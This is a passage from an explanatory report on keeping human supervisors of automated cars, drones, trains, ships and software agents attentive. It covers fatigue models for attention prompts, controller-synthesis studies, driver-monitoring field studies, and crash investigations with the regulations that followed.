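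### Adding a fatigue level to the planner

The remedy is to give the model a fatigue level, F, which rises with each query and falls with time:

F now = F at the last query × e^(−t/τ) + δ

where t is the time since the last query, τ sets how quickly people recover, and δ is the fatigue that each query adds. The simulated driver then has to respond less well as F rises. One simple choice is to multiply the chance that a question rouses an inattentive driver, and the chance of a good response to a real request, by e^(−F).

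Suppose each query adds 0.03 to fatigue, F, and recovery has a time constant of one hour, so about 63% of any fatigue disappears in an hour without questions. At a steady 10 queries an hour, F settles at an average of 0.03 × 10 = 0.3, and responsiveness at e^(−0.3), or 74% of its full value.

The planner then has a penalty for each question that depends on the circumstances. One more query lowers responsiveness by about 3% at first, and the effect fades as the driver recovers. The total loss is equivalent to about 1.8 minutes of whatever the driver's attention is contributing (0.03 × 60 minutes). That loss matters little on an empty motorway but much more shortly before difficult roadworks, so the car should ask one good question there and avoid a series beforehand.

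Fatigue is easier to track than attention because the system records its own questions. With three fatigue levels (low, medium and high), the Berkeley model would grow from 14 states to 42, which is still small. The planner must also look further ahead than the Berkeley one. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9997 per step would make a reward an hour away worth about 44% of an immediate one.

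A single fatigue level is still a simplification. Tiredness may pass within an hour, but a habit of answering without thinking can last for weeks, and trust may return only after several requests that turn out to matter. The model needs two levels if the data contain both a quick and a slow recovery.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates something similar for software agents, using sessions of ten tasks in which each permission prompt makes the next approval more likely. It compares several rules for when to ask. The best rule depends on how quickly fatigue builds up, which the paper assumes. It concludes that fewer prompts help only if the ones that remain are "the ones that matter".

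### A worked example of the best interval

A small calculation shows how fading attention and growing fatigue together determine how often to ask. All the numbers are illustrative. Right after a query, the supervisor's attention is 1. It then decays with a time constant of 10 minutes, so after 10 minutes it has fallen to 0.37. If the system asks every T minutes, average attention between queries is:

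(10 / T) × (1 − e^(−T/10))

The supervisor's responsiveness is e^(−0.03r), where r = 60/T is the number of queries an hour. Average effective attention is average attention multiplied by responsiveness. For a query every 6 minutes, average attention is 0.75 and responsiveness is 0.74, so average effective attention is 0.56.

| Interval | Queries an hour | Average attention | Responsiveness | Effective attention | With fatigue doubled |
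|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 30 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 6 min | 10 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 9 min | 6.7 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 20 min | 3 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

At 2-minute intervals the supervisor is almost always attentive but worn out by questions. At 20 minutes they are fresh but have usually drifted off. The best interval is just over 6 minutes. If each query causes twice as much fatigue (a coefficient of 0.06), it moves to about 9 minutes. There is a rule of thumb for the best interval when fatigue is modest:

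best interval ≈ √(2 × 10 × 60 × 0.03) = 6 minutes

Here 10 is the time constant of attention in minutes and 0.03 is the fatigue coefficient. Because of the square root, doubling either number lengthens the interval by only about 40%.

The peak is quite flat. Any interval from 4 to 10 minutes gives a result within 6% of the best, so a designer doesn't need precise estimates. When fatigue is uncertain, asking too seldom is safer than asking too often. If fatigue turns out to be twice as strong as expected, effective attention falls from 0.37 to 0.15 at 2-minute intervals, but only from 0.40 to 0.36 at 20-minute intervals.

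The result is more sensitive to how attentive the supervisor stays without queries. The example assumes that attention eventually falls to zero. If it settled at half its full value instead, the best interval would be about 11 minutes. If it stayed above about 85%, every query would do more harm than good. This may be why the chimes did not help the attentive students in the drone experiment by Mkrtchyan and colleagues.

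The calculation is more useful for checking the average query rate than for setting a schedule, because a fixed interval doesn't account for the road ahead and drivers can learn its timing. If a planner issues a query every 2 minutes for hours, its designer has probably underestimated fatigue.

### Data that would fix the numbers

The example needs four numbers: how fast attention fades after a query, where it settles without queries, how much fatigue each query adds, and how fast people recover. The experiment described earlier, with randomly assigned delays, would measure the first, and sessions without prompts would measure the second.

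To measure fatigue, researchers should randomly assign people to different query rates, such as 0, 3, 10 and 30 an hour, and give all of them the same few real requests. Existing studies can't replace this experiment. The testers who approved Claude Code's commands lost about 2.4% of their detection rate per prompt, while clinicians accepted 30% fewer reminders for each additional reminder per visit. Part of the gap must come from timing, since the testers' prompts were spread over a session and the clinicians' reminders arrived together, but neither group was answering attention queries.

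Fatigue coefficients are easiest to tell apart at high query rates. Suppose people with no fatigue would answer every real request correctly and in time. At 10 queries an hour, the two coefficients in the example predict success rates of 74% and 55%, which researchers could distinguish with about 100 answers per group. At 3 an hour, the predictions are 91% and 84%, and researchers would need about 280 per group.

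Sessions also have to be long enough for fatigue to build up. If the recovery time is one hour, fatigue from steady questioning reaches only 15% of its eventual level in 10 minutes, the length of the Berkeley game, and 86% in two hours. To measure recovery, the researchers can then stop the queries and test different people after 15 minutes, an hour, four hours and a day.

Once a system is in use, its logs can help keep the estimates up to date. For agents that need human approval, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long people take to approve a proposal and how often they edit or reject one. It also recommends slipping in proposals that are clearly wrong but harmless, and blocking them from taking effect. A car could similarly ask, from time to time, about an object for which the usual answer is wrong, such as a yield sign in an area full of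 stop signs. A driver who quickly answers "stop sign" has stopped looking, and another question of the same kind will not help.

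## When slowing down, returning work or stopping beats another prompt

When another question won't help, a system can still slow down, change its route, hand back some of the work, let the supervisor rest, or stop. Some of these help the next handoff far more than a prompt could. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h detects roadworks 200 metres ahead that it may be unable to handle. It will reach them in 7.2 seconds. Braking gently to 60 km/h (at 2 m/s²) extends that to about 10.1 seconds, which gives the driver almost 3 more seconds to respond. In the Berkeley game, an attention query made distracted people 154 ms faster. The time gained by braking is almost twenty times as long, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

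Slowing down also makes any collision less severe, and a brief slowdown adds little time to the journey. A kilometre takes 24 seconds longer at 60 km/h than at 100 km/h. On a busy motorway, though, drivers behind may not expect it. A car can also slow down and prompt the driver at the same time, so the designer has to decide which combination to use and when.

### The York controller

Calinescu and colleagues, at the University of York, treat prompting and slowing down as a single choice. Their example uses predictions from a neural network, DeepTake, to rate the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The car has two alerts, each on or off, and two speeds, which gives eight possible settings. The alerts are attention reminders, since the driver doesn't have to answer them.

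When the driver is fully attentive, the controller always switches off the alerts and returns to normal speed. Otherwise it can choose any of the eight settings. Its choice can depend on the current setting, so it might add a sound when a light has had no effect. It chooses again at timed intervals until the driver is attentive. A controller is therefore a list of 16 decisions, one for each combination of the two lower attention levels and the eight current settings. With eight options for each decision, there are 8^16 possible controllers, or about 281 trillion.

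The researchers score each candidate on three objectives over a four-hour drive:

- **Nuisance** depends on which alerts are on.
- **Progress** depends on the car's speed.
- **Risk** depends on the speed and the driver's attention together.

To predict these totals, they use a model in which the driver moves between attention levels at certain rates, and the rates depend on the alerts and the speed. If r is the total rate of leaving a level, the chance of leaving it within t seconds is:

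1 − e^(−rt)

In an invented example, a light restores an inattentive driver's attention at a rate of 0.05 per second and a sound at 0.1 per second. The chance that the driver regains attention within 10 seconds is then 39% with the light and 63% with the sound.

A genetic algorithm searches the candidates by repeatedly combining and altering the better ones. For each controller it tries, a program called a model checker calculates the expected nuisance, progress and risk. The search keeps the controllers in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Together these form the Pareto front. The following figures are invented to show how it works:

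| Controller | Nuisance | Distance in 4 hours | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 240 km | 100 |
| Alerts only | 20 | 240 km | 60 |
| Slows down only | 0 | 210 km | 50 |
| Alerts and slows down | 15 | 225 km | 30 |
| Alerts late and slows down for longer | 20 | 205 km | 55 |

Only the last controller can be ruled out, because slowing down alone is better than it on all three objectives. The fourth covers more distance than the third because the alerts regain the driver's attention sooner, so the car spends less time at low speed.

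The controller that does nothing stays on the front because no other controller matches it on both distance and nuisance. Being on the front therefore doesn't make a controller acceptable, so the designer should set a limit on risk first and then choose among the controllers that meet it.

The York search took 99 seconds on a small desktop computer. No search could check every candidate in that time, so it approximates the front. Adding an attention query as a third alert would double the number of settings to 16 and raise the number of possible controllers to 16^32, or about 3 × 10^38. Calinescu and colleagues had not yet tested how well their method handles larger problems.

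The researchers did not test the controller on drivers in that paper. The harder problem is estimating the rates at which drivers gain and lose attention. The designer has to do this from published studies, experiments or recordings of real journeys, and the researchers found little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. If the estimates exaggerate how well alerts work, the search will favour alerts when slowing down would be safer.

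### When the attention reading is wrong

The York team planned a simulator study of the complete system. Its later paper, *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024), instead deals with errors in the attention reading. The team designed controllers for a 45-minute drive with three alerts (light, sound and vibration) and no changes of speed. They aimed to minimise risk and nuisance while keeping each below a set limit.

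The researchers first designed controllers as if the neural network were always right. None met both limits, and their results differed from the predictions. The researchers then measured how often the network confused one attention level with another and included those errors in the model.

They also added two checks on each reading. One tests whether the network is at least 80% confident, and the other tests whether a small change in the sensor data would change its output. Readings that passed were much more likely to be correct, so the controller could treat them differently from the rest. The confidence check brought the trade-offs much closer to those of a car with perfect readings, and adding the other check made almost no further difference.

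A designer can easily copy the confidence check. When a reading of the driver's attention fails the check, the car can treat the driver as one level less attentive than the reading indicates, or ask a question to find out how attentive the driver is.

The network learned from data on human drivers, but the controllers were evaluated only in simulation. Three years after the first paper, there was still no evidence of how real drivers respond to the York controller.

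### Planning around a tired supervisor

The York controller is designed to change the driver's attention. A system can instead adapt its own plan to the supervisor's condition. Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) took this approach in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, using a drone that photographs points on a road network. The drone does most of the flying, and a human operator aims the camera. If a picture is poor, the drone circles and the operator tries again.

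In the main example, the operator gets a good picture 90% of the time under low workload and 80% under high workload. After ten attempts, fatigue multiplies both figures by 0.7. If the two workload levels are equally likely, the average success rate falls from 85% to about 60%, so each point takes about 1.7 attempts instead of 1.2. That adds roughly half a circuit, or 5 time units, per point, compared with the 60 time units it takes to fly each stretch of road.

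This helps explain why fatigue influenced the drone's plan less than the operator's choice of roads did. On one mission, the fastest plan took about 400 time units but entered danger zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding them completely took at least 1,040 time units. Feng and colleagues call their numbers fictional and use them only to demonstrate the method. With real figures, the method could show whether a supervisor's fatigue matters enough for a system to respond to it.

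Their model also assumes that fatigue sets in after a fixed number of tasks. Costen, Rigter and colleagues object in *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* that people tire at different rates. In their version of the drone mission, the operator may become tired after any task. The planner can't observe this directly, so it has to decide from the pictures whether the human or the software should do the next task. An alert human succeeds 90% of the time, a tired one 30% and the software 60%.

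For a single picture, the human is the better choice if the belief that they are alert is above 50%. Suppose that belief is 80% and the next picture is poor. It then falls to:

(0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.70) ≈ 36%

The software should take over after one bad picture. The planner gets its information about the operator from work that had to be done anyway, not from a question.

In 2,000 simulated missions, this planner used less fuel than one that assumed a fixed onset of fatigue. It also performed much better when operators tired sooner than the model predicted. However, all the operators were simulated, and a tired operator never recovered, so the model can't show the value of a break. Once the software is in control, the human also produces no more pictures to judge, so an attention query would be useful for finding out whether the person is fit to resume.

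### Avoiding the handoff

A system that predicts trouble may be able to avoid it without prompting its supervisor. In *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020) propose a planner that simulates where a car's current decisions will lead. If the car is heading for a situation it can't handle reliably, the planner looks for an alternative, such as a different manoeuvre. If it finds none, the car can at least request a handoff earlier. The paper describes the design and a possible simulator study but gives no results.

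A car can also avoid a handoff through its choice of route. Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, link two planners. One is a POMDP that chooses messages to the driver based on the time left, the last message, the driver's state and accumulated annoyance, and can abort the handoff, for example by pulling over. The other chooses the route, using the first planner's estimate of how likely a handoff is to succeed.

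Suppose, with invented numbers, that the quickest route takes 30 minutes but includes a road where the driver has to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car pulls over and the trip takes 20 minutes longer. Another route takes 31 minutes, and the driver never has to take over.

| Chance that the handoff succeeds | Expected time, quickest route | Expected time, other route | Better choice |
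|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 30.4 min | 31 min | Quickest route |
| 90% | 32 min | 31 min | Other route |

A driver who is absorbed in a film may therefore be better off with the detour, which lets them keep watching. The detour becomes worthwhile once the chance of failure exceeds 5%. An attention query before the turning could help the car choose, but only if the answer might move its estimate of that chance across the 5% threshold.

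### Returning manual work for a while

Planning around supervisors leaves them with even less to do. If monotony has dulled their attention, giving them back some of the work may be the better remedy. The best-known evidence comes from *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). In three 30-minute flight simulation sessions, people steered and managed fuel by hand while software managed the engines. They also had to notice when the software failed to deal with an engine fault.

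For the first 40 minutes, every group detected few of these failures. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for 10 minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. In the automated periods that followed, both groups detected significantly more failures than people who had never had manual control. By contrast, the Berkeley experiment found no reliable effect just 20 seconds after a query.

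A period of manual work also gives people practice at the job they may have to take over, which a question about a road sign can't do. This practice matters most where skills fade through lack of use.

The result may not apply to every kind of supervision. The participants were busy with two other manual tasks throughout, unlike a driver with nothing to do. The researchers also returned to them the same task in which failures later occurred. Unrelated work might not help, and Hart's drone supervisors sometimes did harm with the extra work they found for themselves.

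The timing also has to be safe. A car could ask a rested but bored driver to steer for ten minutes on a quiet road before a difficult stretch. It should not do this to wake up someone who is falling asleep. The car has to confirm that the driver is ready before it hands over control.

### Breaks and shift changes

A tired supervisor needs less work. Mackworth's participants recovered completely after a half-hour break, and less than two minutes of rest improved performance in Helton and Russell's larger experiment. The watches in both experiments were short, and the participants were not sleepy or at the end of a night shift, so the results don't show how long a break a supervisor in either state would need.

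In a control room, two people can take turns. Alternating every half-hour would follow Mackworth's schedule but require frequent handovers. Bainbridge's plant operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. If each supervisor watched alongside a colleague for 15 minutes before a 30-minute turn, they would lose half of their rest period. Longer turns are more practical where the process takes time to understand, and shorter ones where the incoming supervisor can grasp the situation at a glance.

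The outgoing supervisor should say what has happened and what may happen next. Before they leave, the system could ask the incoming supervisor one or two questions about the current situation. This is a good use of attention queries because the incoming supervisor expects to be tested and someone else can still respond if the answers are wrong.

A driver alone in a car has no one to take over and, at Level 2, can't rest while supervising, so the car should suggest a stop early enough for the driver to reach a suitable place. At Level 3, the driver may already be resting from watching the road, and the remaining concern is whether they are awake enough to respond.

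### What a safe stop changes

How much a system should rely on any of these measures depends on what happens if nobody responds. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, calls a system "strong" if it always stays in a safe state while it waits for human help, allowing for realistic delays and mistakes, and "weak" otherwise. A Mars rover that detects a problem can enter a safe mode and keep its battery charged while it waits for instructions from Earth, but it can't be rescued if its battery runs flat and can't be recharged.

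Zilberstein proposes that a planner should put safety first and only then reduce the cost of reaching the goal. If a designer instead combines nuisance, progress and risk into a single score, enough progress could compensate for a loss of safety.

A strong system can afford to ask less, because a poor response costs time and doesn't cause an accident. The earlier hand calculation shows how much this matters. Keep its figures, but suppose a wrong answer now means only a ten-minute stop. A question to a driver who is certainly inattentive would save:

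0.3 (chance of a real request) × 0.6 (chance of rousing the driver) × 0.072 (gain in accuracy) × 600 seconds ≈ 8 seconds

If answering and getting back to the interrupted task take 15 seconds, the question isn't worth asking, even under conditions that favour it.

The same arithmetic would justify asking many more questions when a system is weak, but the questions can't make the system safe. In the Berkeley simulation, the best policy still left 1.8% of real requests without a correct answer. If 10,000 cars each drove for an hour a day and needed help once every 100 hours, they would make 100 requests a day, and at that rate almost two would fail. If each failure could cause a serious crash, no designer should rely on prompts to prevent it.

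The York team makes the same assumption about safety. It considers DeepTake accurate enough for its controller because the intended car can always perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to safety without human help. The same accuracy would not be enough in a car that couldn't do this.

Stopping can also be dangerous. The lane-keeping system that Calinescu and colleagues consider may stop in a motorway lane, so they give the manoeuvre its own risk value and treat it as a last resort. A lay-by or an exit is usually safer, but the car has to decide whether to use it before getting there. Suppose there is a lay-by 2 km ahead and no other for 10 km. At 60 km/h, the car has two minutes to find out whether its driver can handle the roadworks beyond. It is worth asking the driver a question here because a poor answer would be a reason to pull in.

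A fallback also works only if the system detects that it needs one. A Level 2 car that misreads a lane marking with high confidence will neither request a handoff nor stop, so its ability to brake doesn't protect against this kind of failure. The designer can restrict the automation to roads where such failures are very rare, or keep the driver involved in the steering. If neither makes the system safe enough on a given road, it isn't ready to be used there.

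### When a software agent starts making mistakes

Software agents are often easier to stop than cars, unless stopping leaves a task half finished. They also need human control for a different reason, which is that one mistake can lead to another. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) studied records of coding agents and found that models that used an agent's recent errors predicted new ones better than models that didn't. The test set contained only 52 errors in 78 sessions, and the researchers describe their labels as provisional.

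If this pattern holds, a cluster of errors is a reason for the supervisor to take over for a while, even if they have answered every approval prompt carefully. Another prompt would let the agent continue from a record that may already contain false information.

Yan and colleagues also include a penalty for each switch between human and agent, which discourages constant handoffs. Their policy did better than leaving either one in charge throughout, but only in synthetic tests. It assumes that the supervisor notices errors promptly and that checking makes further errors less likely. If errors are noticed late, they can pile up before anyone takes over, and steady supervision may be better than waiting for a warning sign.

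### Choosing a response

The table below lists these options. Its time limits are rough judgements for driving, and other systems will need their own. The ten-second limit allows for drivers who take over much more slowly than average. It also leaves time to look ahead, since Zilberstein cites evidence that drivers who don't look across a bend 5 to 8 seconds before reaching it fail to slow down enough. When the cause of inattention is unclear, the designer should assume fatigue, because giving a tired person more work is the more dangerous mistake.

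| Time before help may be needed | Safe fallback? | Cause of inattention | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | Yes | Any | Slow down, request a handoff, and start the fallback in time to finish it if nobody responds |
| Under 10 seconds | No | Any | Slow down as far as traffic allows and demand a takeover; don't allow the automation on such roads again |
| 10 seconds to 2 minutes | Yes | Phone, film or wandering mind | Ask one question about the scene; slow down or use the fallback if the answer is late or wrong |
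| 10 seconds to 2 minutes | No | Phone, film or wandering mind | Slow down and request the handoff now |
| Several minutes | Either | Monotony, in a rested person | Confirm that they are ready, then return some manual work while conditions are easy |
| Several minutes | Yes | Fatigue or sleepiness | Take a route that needs no handoff, bring in a fresh supervisor, or stop somewhere safe for a rest |
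| Several minutes | No | Fatigue or sleepiness | Bring in a fresh supervisor, or end the trip or task before help is needed |
| No deadline | Yes | Busy with other work | Wait, and ask only what the system needs to know |
| Unknown, because the system may not notice its own failure | No | Any | Don't rely on prompts; restrict where the automation runs or keep the person involved in the task |

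## Checking how people answer prompts after weeks and years of use

People learn how a prompt works, and some of what they learn helps them avoid paying attention. In a month-long study of 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot, drivers got better at stopping warnings before they escalated, but they also spent more of the time around each warning with their hands off the wheel. A company that tracked only escalated warnings would have concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive. To catch this, a designer has to record what people do between prompts and how they perform when the system needs them.

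### A month with Tesla's Autopilot

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed participants who each used a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as their own car for a month. Twelve were men, and their average age was 39. None had driven with partial automation before, and they began with about an hour and a half of training. Cameras recorded their faces, their hands and the road.

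Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it constantly. At the time, the car judged attention only from a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no force for a while, the car showed a small icon, a flashing blue light and a message telling the driver to turn the wheel slightly. This reminder was silent for up to 15 seconds, then sounded one tone, then two, and finally a continuous tone while the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Drivers could stop the sequence without looking at the road, by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it.

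Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent first stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel, if both were off | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
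| A hand already on the wheel when the warning began | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

First-stage reminders became shorter after the first week. Mueller and colleagues describe this as drivers learning to respond more quickly, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took as long to put a hand back in week 4 as in week 1. Drivers may instead have learned which movement would cancel the reminder. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after the reminder stopped.

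Over the whole month, drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of about half the reminders, but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Many early reminders were therefore close to false alarms, but by week 4 most went to people who had let go. If the percentages in the table hold for the reminders that the cameras couldn't capture clearly, reminders to drivers with both hands off the wheel rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles, while all first-stage reminders rose by 26%.

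Other behaviour changed in the same direction between the first and fourth weeks. From 10 seconds before a first-stage reminder to 10 seconds after it, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The shares of time spent looking away from both the road and the car's display and doing activities unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points.

The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder and 56% of the time during it. The drop was mostly due to glances at the central screen, where the reminder appeared. Afterward, their glances nearly returned to the earlier pattern. A silent reminder on a central screen can therefore add to the distraction it is supposed to correct.

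Lockouts became rarer, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts deter misuse. The evidence is limited, because one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts and the study had no comparison group without them. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video of the hands, the driver was already touching the wheel when the first reminder appeared. Some lockouts may therefore have happened partly because drivers didn't understand what the sensor needed.

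The study's participants were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot, and a month is too short to show whether their habits had settled. The detailed analysis covers only the seconds around each warning, so it can't show how attentive people were over a whole trip. About a third of the first-stage reminders had no usable eye data, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

### Why a falling escalation rate can mislead

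An escalation means that someone ignored a prompt for too long. A driver who learns the time limit can avoid escalations without paying more attention. In a hypothetical car that reminds its driver after 30 seconds of inattention and escalates 15 seconds later, the driver could look away for almost 45 seconds at a time without triggering an escalation.

| In one hour | First week | Fourth week |
|---|---|---|
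| Periods of inattention | 2 | 20 |
| Length of each | 50 s | 32 s |
| Reminders | 2 | 20 |
| Escalations | 2 | 0 |
| Total time inattentive | 100 s | 640 s |

Escalations have disappeared, but the driver is inattentive for more than six times as long. The Tesla figures show a much milder version of this pattern. Escalations fell by 64%, but the total time under warning rose by about 8%, from about 970 seconds per 1,000 miles in the first week to 1,040 in the fourth. These totals are the number of warnings multiplied by their estimated length.

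The drop in escalations may still have made driving safer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that helped run the study, notes in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that crash risk grows with the length of a lapse. But it adds that short lapses could become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are worth little. The study did not measure crashes, so it can't show which effect was larger.

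The problem doesn't seem to be unique to Tesla. In a companion study, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave 29 people a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks. Three groups drove with successive versions of the software. All three ate, groomed themselves or used devices more often with the automation on than with it off. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third showed little change, but was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

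Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people learned when to expect reminders after fairly brief exposure. They suggest that warnings should start sooner and escalate faster for drivers who keep triggering them, though nobody has tested this. Random intervals would be harder to learn, but even the longest would have to be short enough to be safe, because drivers may learn that one.

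A good attention query makes the driver look at the road, but drivers can learn its usual timing and answer.

### Drivers who met the requirements and still crashed

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has found many crashes in which drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviews 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. For 109 of these, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was at least 10 seconds. The review can't show how risky Autopilot is per mile, because it covers only crashes.

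Cameras catch some lapses in attention that steering sensors miss, but they miss others. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of two Ford crashes. The Board can recommend changes but not order them. Both cars were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that tracks where drivers are looking and lets them take their hands off the wheel on approved roads.

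In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a stationary car and killed that car's driver. The Ford had warned its own driver 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and he had responded both times. In the last 5 seconds, he looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and looked back at the road after each glance, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each brief look at the road reset the timer for the next warning, and the Ford classified him as attentive until the crash. The NTSB estimates that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

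In Philadelphia a week later, another Ford hit two stopped cars and killed both drivers. A camera image from 2 seconds before the crash shows the Ford's driver holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position in a similar car, the system classified someone reading a phone there as looking through the windscreen. The driver was also impaired and speeding, so better monitoring might not have prevented the crash.

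The driver in San Antonio answered both warnings, so a log of response times would have shown nothing wrong, but the total time he spent looking away would have revealed the problem.

### Vigilance devices in train cabs

Railways have used a simple form of attention query for decades. A vigilance device regularly requires the driver to perform an action that isn't needed to run the train. In Britain, a typical device sounds about once a minute if the driver hasn't used the controls. The driver then has a few seconds to release a pedal and press it again before the brakes come on. The German equivalent, Sifa, requires the driver to release a pedal or button at least every 30 seconds. If they don't, a light comes on, a buzzer follows 2.5 seconds later, and the train brakes after another 2.5 seconds.

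These devices work well if a driver has collapsed or is in a long, deep sleep, but a short sleep can fall between two prompts. If a tone sounds every 60 seconds, a 10-second sleep has about a one-in-six chance of coinciding with it. RAIB (2007), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes a driver who had been awake for about 22 hours. He fell into a microsleep, a sleep lasting seconds, as he approached a red signal, and woke only after his train had derailed.

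Similar accidents have continued. RAIB's *Two signal passed at danger incidents at Reading Westbury Line Junction* (2016) covers two freight trains that passed red signals after their drivers momentarily fell asleep near the end of a night shift. The Independent's *Train driver fell asleep before crashing at London station, investigation finds* reports that a passenger train hit the buffers at London Bridge in December 2024 because its driver had a microsleep.

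Even a few seconds of inaction can be too long near the end of a line. World of Railways' *Buffer stop collision at Enfield Town station* (2023) describes a driver who made no control movements for just over seven seconds as his train approached the buffers at about 10 mph, and no automatic system applied the brakes. Whatever the reason he didn't act, a device that prompts once a minute could hardly have helped.

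A driver may also press the pedal out of habit while barely awake, because the movement is always the same and doesn't require looking at the track. If the tone sounds every minute, a driver could repeat the movement up to 480 times in an eight-hour shift. The train's data recorder can't show how often drivers respond while half asleep, because those presses look the same as alert ones. Shorter intervals between tones would catch more microsleeps but also give drivers more practice at answering automatically.

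TAIC, New Zealand's transport accident investigator, recommended that the operator Tranz Rail revise its vigilance device to protect better against short microsleeps, and Tranz Rail agreed. One option is to require a less predictable action, such as pressing whichever of two buttons lights up. This would be harder to do half asleep, but it wouldn't show whether the driver had seen the next signal.

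Another option is to monitor the driver directly. After a tram derailed in Croydon in 2016, killing seven people, British investigators recommended that the tram company look into technology to monitor drivers' alertness and to brake automatically if a tram is going too fast. According to Rail Engineer's *Microsleep causes accidents*, the drivers' union called strikes when the company tried to introduce an infrared monitoring device. Automatic braking has the advantage of not depending on the driver's alertness.

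### Watch alarms on ships

A ship's officer may stand watch alone on the bridge for hours, with an autopilot steering. The International Maritime Organization's standard for bridge watch alarms, adopted in 2002, sets out how the alarm must check on that person and whom it must call if nobody answers:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Every 3 to 12 minutes, as set by the ship | A light flashes on the bridge |
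| 15 seconds later | An alarm sounds on the bridge |
| Another 15 seconds later | An alarm sounds where the captain or a backup officer can hear it |
| Another 90 seconds later | An alarm calls other crew members who can help |

On larger ships, the last delay can be up to three minutes so that the backup officer has time to reach the bridge. Holding the reset button down doesn't postpone the next check.

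The intervals are much longer than on trains because ships usually have more time. Even so, a ship travelling at 15 knots covers three nautical miles in 12 minutes, which may be too far near a coast. The alarm also calls someone else, which is the more useful idea for other systems. A control room or a drone operator could adopt it.

A watch alarm is useless if the crew turn it off. When the cargo ship *Lysblink Seaways* ran aground in western Scotland in 2015, British investigators found that the officer on watch had been drinking and that the watch alarm was not switched on. The operator can't tell from a log of answered prompts that an alarm was off, so it also has to record when the prompts were switched on.

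### A test driver with too little prompting

Professional supervisors also need checks. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The job of the Uber employee in the driver's seat was to watch the road and intervene when necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report concluded that the car's operator had been visually distracted by her phone throughout the trip. She looked down for about 5 seconds and looked up about a second before impact. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. An alert sounded only in the last 0.2 seconds.

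Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars some months before the crash. A camera recorded the remaining operator, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. The investigators listed this weak oversight and the lack of measures against complacency among the causes. Uber later went back to two operators per car and added real-time monitoring.

An attention query would probably not have roused the operator in time to save Herzberg. If one had come at a random point in every three minutes, it would have had about a 3% chance of falling in those 5 seconds. But an operator who was watching her phone for much of a shift would have answered many queries late, and her managers could have found out before the crash. For a professional supervisor, the pattern of answers over several shifts may therefore be more useful than the brief alertness each query produces. The pattern only helps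 if the employer reviews the answers, though, and Uber seldom used the recordings it already had.

### What current rules require

The main rules for cars require attention reminders rather than attention queries. The United Nations regulations apply in many countries, including those in the European Union, but not in the United States.

| Rule | Applies to | When the car must warn the driver |
|---|---|---|
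| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 lane keeping | When fewer than two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, have appeared in the last 30 seconds |
| UN Regulation 171 | Level 2 systems | After about 5 seconds with hands off the wheel, where the system requires them, or eyes off the road |
| EU distraction-warning rules | New cars, with or without automation | After 3.5 seconds of looking away at 50 km/h or more, or 6 seconds at lower speeds |
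| Euro NCAP tests | Cars seeking top safety ratings | After 3 seconds of looking away, or 10 seconds in total within 30 |

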